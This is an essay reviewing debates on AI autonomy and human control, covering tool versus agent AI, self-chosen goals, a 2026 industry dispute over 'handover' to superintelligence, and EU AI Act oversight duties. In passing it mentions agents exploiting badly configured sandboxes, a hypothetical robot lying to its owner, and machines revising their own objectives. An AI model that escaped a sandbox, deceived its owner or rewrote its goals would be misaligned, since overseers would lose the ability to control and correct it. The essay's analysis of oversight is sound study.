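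Mitchell and colleagues drew on product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and earlier research. These sources give reasons to expect more harm, but they do not measure it. In one case where researchers have measured harm, they found less of it. Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, even though their passengers give up all control of the driving. Whether handing over a task adds risk depends on how the machine compares with the person it replaces. The claim is more convincing about the worst case, because a machine with more freedom can fail in more ways.

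The paper is also ambiguous about what it opposes. Its text defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but its list of levels omits that phrase. Ordinary coding agents are already fully autonomous according to the list, which would mean nobody should have developed them. The definition in the text would allow a coding agent inside a sound sandbox, which makes the recommendation close to what security engineers already advise. This second reading is easier to defend, provided that the sandbox works, but agents have exploited badly configured ones.

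Mitchell and colleagues cite as a warning a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Those people had time to check and a second source of information. The incident is a strong argument for requiring a human decision before a nuclear launch, but it does not apply to an airbag, which leaves no time to check, and it is weaker for a reviewer who sees only a one-line command.

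Supporters of full autonomy say it could help scientists understand human intelligence, or make up for human error and irrationality. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should always keep some control, even over an AI as generally capable as a person. Neither benefit obviously requires giving up the ability to stop the machine.

### Would a truly autonomous machine be ethical?

*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker, 2018) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion because it uses "autonomy" in a sense that goes back to Kant. Hooker counts behaviour as autonomous action only if it can be explained by coherent reasons the agent had, as well as by physical causes. A person who holds their breath to stop hiccups has such a reason, while a mosquito bites only because of its chemistry and biology.

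The link to ethics comes from the idea that if a reason justifies an action for one agent, it must justify it for every agent in the same position. Suppose a robot lies because deceiving its owner is convenient. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer achieve its purpose. The robot's reason contradicts itself, so it cannot explain the lie as an action. By similar arguments, Hooker derives duties to promote others' welfare and to respect their autonomy. On this view, unethical behaviour is not autonomous.

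If the argument works, it is true by definition, so it offers little reassurance about any particular machine. A robot that wrecks the furniture is not autonomous in Hooker's sense, but it has still done the damage. Before giving a robot more freedom, its owner would have to know whether it really acts on coherent reasons, which is as hard as knowing whether it is safe. A machine could also pass the test by stating its reasons very narrowly. A robot that lies only on Tuesdays when guests are coming can consistently accept that every robot in that position should do the same. Hooker could reply that the day of the week is not part of the robot's real reason, but someone would then have to find out what the real reason is.

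Hooker's conclusion is also less permissive than the title suggests. The paper does not argue that anyone should build such machines, and it accepts that they would need safeguards against malfunction. Designers could choose the machine's goals, as long as the goals were ethical. An owner could install a fix that stops the robot whenever it starts damaging the furniture, and an autonomous robot would agree to be switched off for repair. The owner could not, however, throw it away just because a newer model had come out, which may be a reason not to build one.

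### Control and automation together

Shneiderman rejects the choice between human control and automation, and plots them on separate axes.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycle, piano | Camera, lift |
| **Low human control** | Mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

Shneiderman argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both human control and automation, especially for complex tasks that people do not understand well. But he also sees value in full computer control where a machine must act quickly, and in full human control where the point is to enjoy mastering a skill, such as playing the piano.

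Both machines and people can have too much control. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had an automatic system, MCAS, that relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wings to the airflow. Its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to override it. This led to deadly crashes. Too much human control is also dangerous, for example when a train driver can take a sharp curve at any speed. Some American railways have a system that prevents drivers from taking curves too fast.

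Any single decision still involves a trade-off between human control and automation, but Shneiderman's two axes work because people can also control other things. He suggests, for example, that regional centres supervise thousands of cars, as air traffic controllers supervise aircraft, and change speed limits with the weather. The staff would have a lot of control over traffic but almost none over how a particular car changes lanes. A driver who wanted to control that car might not agree that the system offers much human control as well as automation.

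Schraagen makes a similar division for weapons. *Mission autonomy* is deciding what a weapon should do and within which constraints. People do this, sometimes hundreds of them working for months. *Platform autonomy* is the weapon's own ability to select and attack targets within those constraints. Schraagen concludes that all current weapons have only bounded autonomy, by analogy with Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason well only within simplified models of the world.

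Autonomous weapons do not switch themselves on or choose their own wars, but the limits people set on them can still be far too loose. A loitering munition such as the Harpy circles over a wide area until it detects a given type of target, like an enemy radar, and then flies into it. People chose the area and the type of target, but they may not know who is standing next to the radar when the weapon strikes. A weapon that used face recognition could misidentify someone despite its programmed limits.

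Schraagen doubts that commanders would accept a weapon that rewrites its own rules, because they could not predict what it would do. That is a good reason for an army to avoid such weapons, though it might take the risk if an enemy had them or kept jamming its radio links. Schraagen also cites the disappointing history of self-driving cars as a reason for scepticism. That comparison is weaker now that driverless taxis have covered well over 100 million miles, but they did so on selected routes, which fits the claim that autonomy is bounded.

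### Could AI just give advice?

Another way to keep people in control is to build AI that never acts. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even a very advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a "tool" would work out which action best serves a goal and show the user that action, with its likely effects and some alternatives. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then carry out the action. Karnofsky thought researchers worried about dangerous AI had neglected the idea of building tools.

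The essayist Gwern Branwen replied that tools would lose out to agents, first for economic reasons and second because acting makes a system more capable. If a job has 200 steps and a person needs two minutes to read and carry out each recommendation, using a tool takes almost seven hours of the person's time. Using an agent takes only the time needed to give the instructions and check the result, so a company that insists on tools will be slower and more expensive than competitors that use agents. An agent can also choose which data to collect, run an experiment and decide which calculations deserve more computing time, while a tool has to work with what it receives.

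The spread of agents by 2026 supports the economic argument, at least in software. Gardhouse and colleagues write that AI agents have entered the mainstream and that people increasingly use AI for more than single responses. Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Anthropic sells coding agents, so it is not a typical company, and the figure does not show how much people directed the work. But programmers who once copied suggestions from a chatbot now let agents edit files and run tests, as Branwen's argument predicted.

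Branwen's second claim is harder to test, because newer agents also use better models. A fair test would give the same model the same problems with and without the ability to act. The claim is plausible for programming, where an agent that runs its code can see the error message and try again. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a system that only gives advice can still compete when answers are easy to check and no action is urgent.

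Karnofsky's proposal also protects people less than it appears to. If users follow nearly every recommendation, a tool has almost as much influence as an agent and is only slower. The paid testers who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw were, in effect, using a tool. The agents that have spread since 2012 act alone on some things, ask about others and cannot do the rest, an arrangement that neither side of the dispute concentrated on.

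### Hard choices and self-chosen goals

The best argument for letting a machine change its own goals concerns choices where those goals conflict. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. If they were equally good, slightly improving one would make it better than the other, but with incommensurable options it does not.

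Most automated decision-makers cannot detect this, because they combine their objectives into a single score using fixed weights. Engineers tune a self-driving car's weights for safety, comfort and progress in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the result is the one correct ethical judgement. Wang suggests using several sets of weights, each of which a reasonable person could accept, and treating the choice as hard if they lead to different decisions. Suppose a car can take a fast route that scores 8 for speed and 4 for quiet, or a quiet route that scores 5 for speed and 7 for quiet.

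| Weight on speed | Fast route | Quiet route | Slightly improved fast route (8.2 and 4.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |

The two sets of weights disagree, and the small improvement does not change that, so the choice is hard.

Identifying a hard choice does not resolve it. People can sometimes deliberate until they form a preference they did not have before. Wang argues that a machine could do the same only by modifying its own objectives, and that the benefits and drawbacks of letting it do so are unclear. A machine cannot always hand every hard choice back to a person. Driving may involve many such choices, and a car that returned them all to the driver would be dangerous and defeat its purpose.

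A less drastic solution is for people to decide in advance what the machine does when its weights disagree. For example, the car could always take the quiet route. This rule is somewhat arbitrary, but people can inspect and change it. A car that revised its own weights would also make some arbitrary decisions, and each revision would make its earlier record a poorer guide to what it would do next. Wang's argument supports involving people in slow and important choices, such as how to allocate donated livers, more than it supports letting machines choose their own goals.

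### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions to *superintelligent* AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The employees reportedly reasoned that if AI could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, it would be irrational or even unethical to refuse. They compared handing over authority to letting cars drive themselves once statistics show they are safer.

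The article also reported remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and had argued that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries used them first. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

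Rivals objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," wrote Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

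Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He said the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while not "actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report.

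Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considers the Axios framing uncharitable and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The Straits Times notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

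The two sides' stated positions are close. Both companies sell agents that do more and more work alone, and both leaders say that people must govern. The distinction between governing and doing a task works for driving, where people largely agree on what counts as success and can count crashes. Governing includes choosing goals, so no comparable statistics could show that a machine does it better. The distinction is less clear for tasks that shape later choices. Designing the next generation of AI is a task, but it could affect people's future more than most laws do. Amodei himself makes an exception for it and wants meaningful human supervision of that work.

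People could also lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. Dean Ball of OpenAI told a Harvard audience in October that many people in the industry expect AI to take over running institutions because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). This is Branwen's argument about competition applied to whole societies. Mowshowitz believes that no AI company has a workable plan to avoid this outcome, short of not building superintelligent AI.

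Both companies have since proposed limits on the technology itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said these could loosen as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow. On the same day, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These proposals are more specific than slogans about agency, but a company can abandon a limit it has set for itself.

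### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for sensitive areas such as education and the courts, but probably not an agent that sorts a company's email. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

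These duties do not apply yet. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Providers must build in oversight measures or specify them for the organisations that use the system. Those organisations must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if certain risks arise, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not clearly oblige them to carry out the provider's measures.

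The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that does not require anyone to approve each target. As Schraagen reads the definition, a person activates the weapon but need not be able to override it.

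The common objection that required oversight can remove the benefit of autonomy is strong if a person must approve every action. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that required oversight can be costly and undermine the main selling point of agents, which is that they work alone. At 30 seconds per approval, an agent that takes 600 actions an hour would need five hours of review for every hour of work. But the duties in Article 14 concern the ability to understand, override and stop a system, not approval of every action. Employing someone who can stop an agent costs little while it works normally, especially if they watch several agents at once.

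It is harder to say whether the stop button would help. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it, and that undoing an agent's work requires a safe state to return to. When an agent takes irreversible actions in new situations, there may be no foreseen trigger and no safe state, and a person may not notice the problem in time. A provider could meet the duty more convincingly by also limiting what the agent can do before anyone reacts. Article 14 requires oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for such a design, but also for a provider to install a button and do little else.
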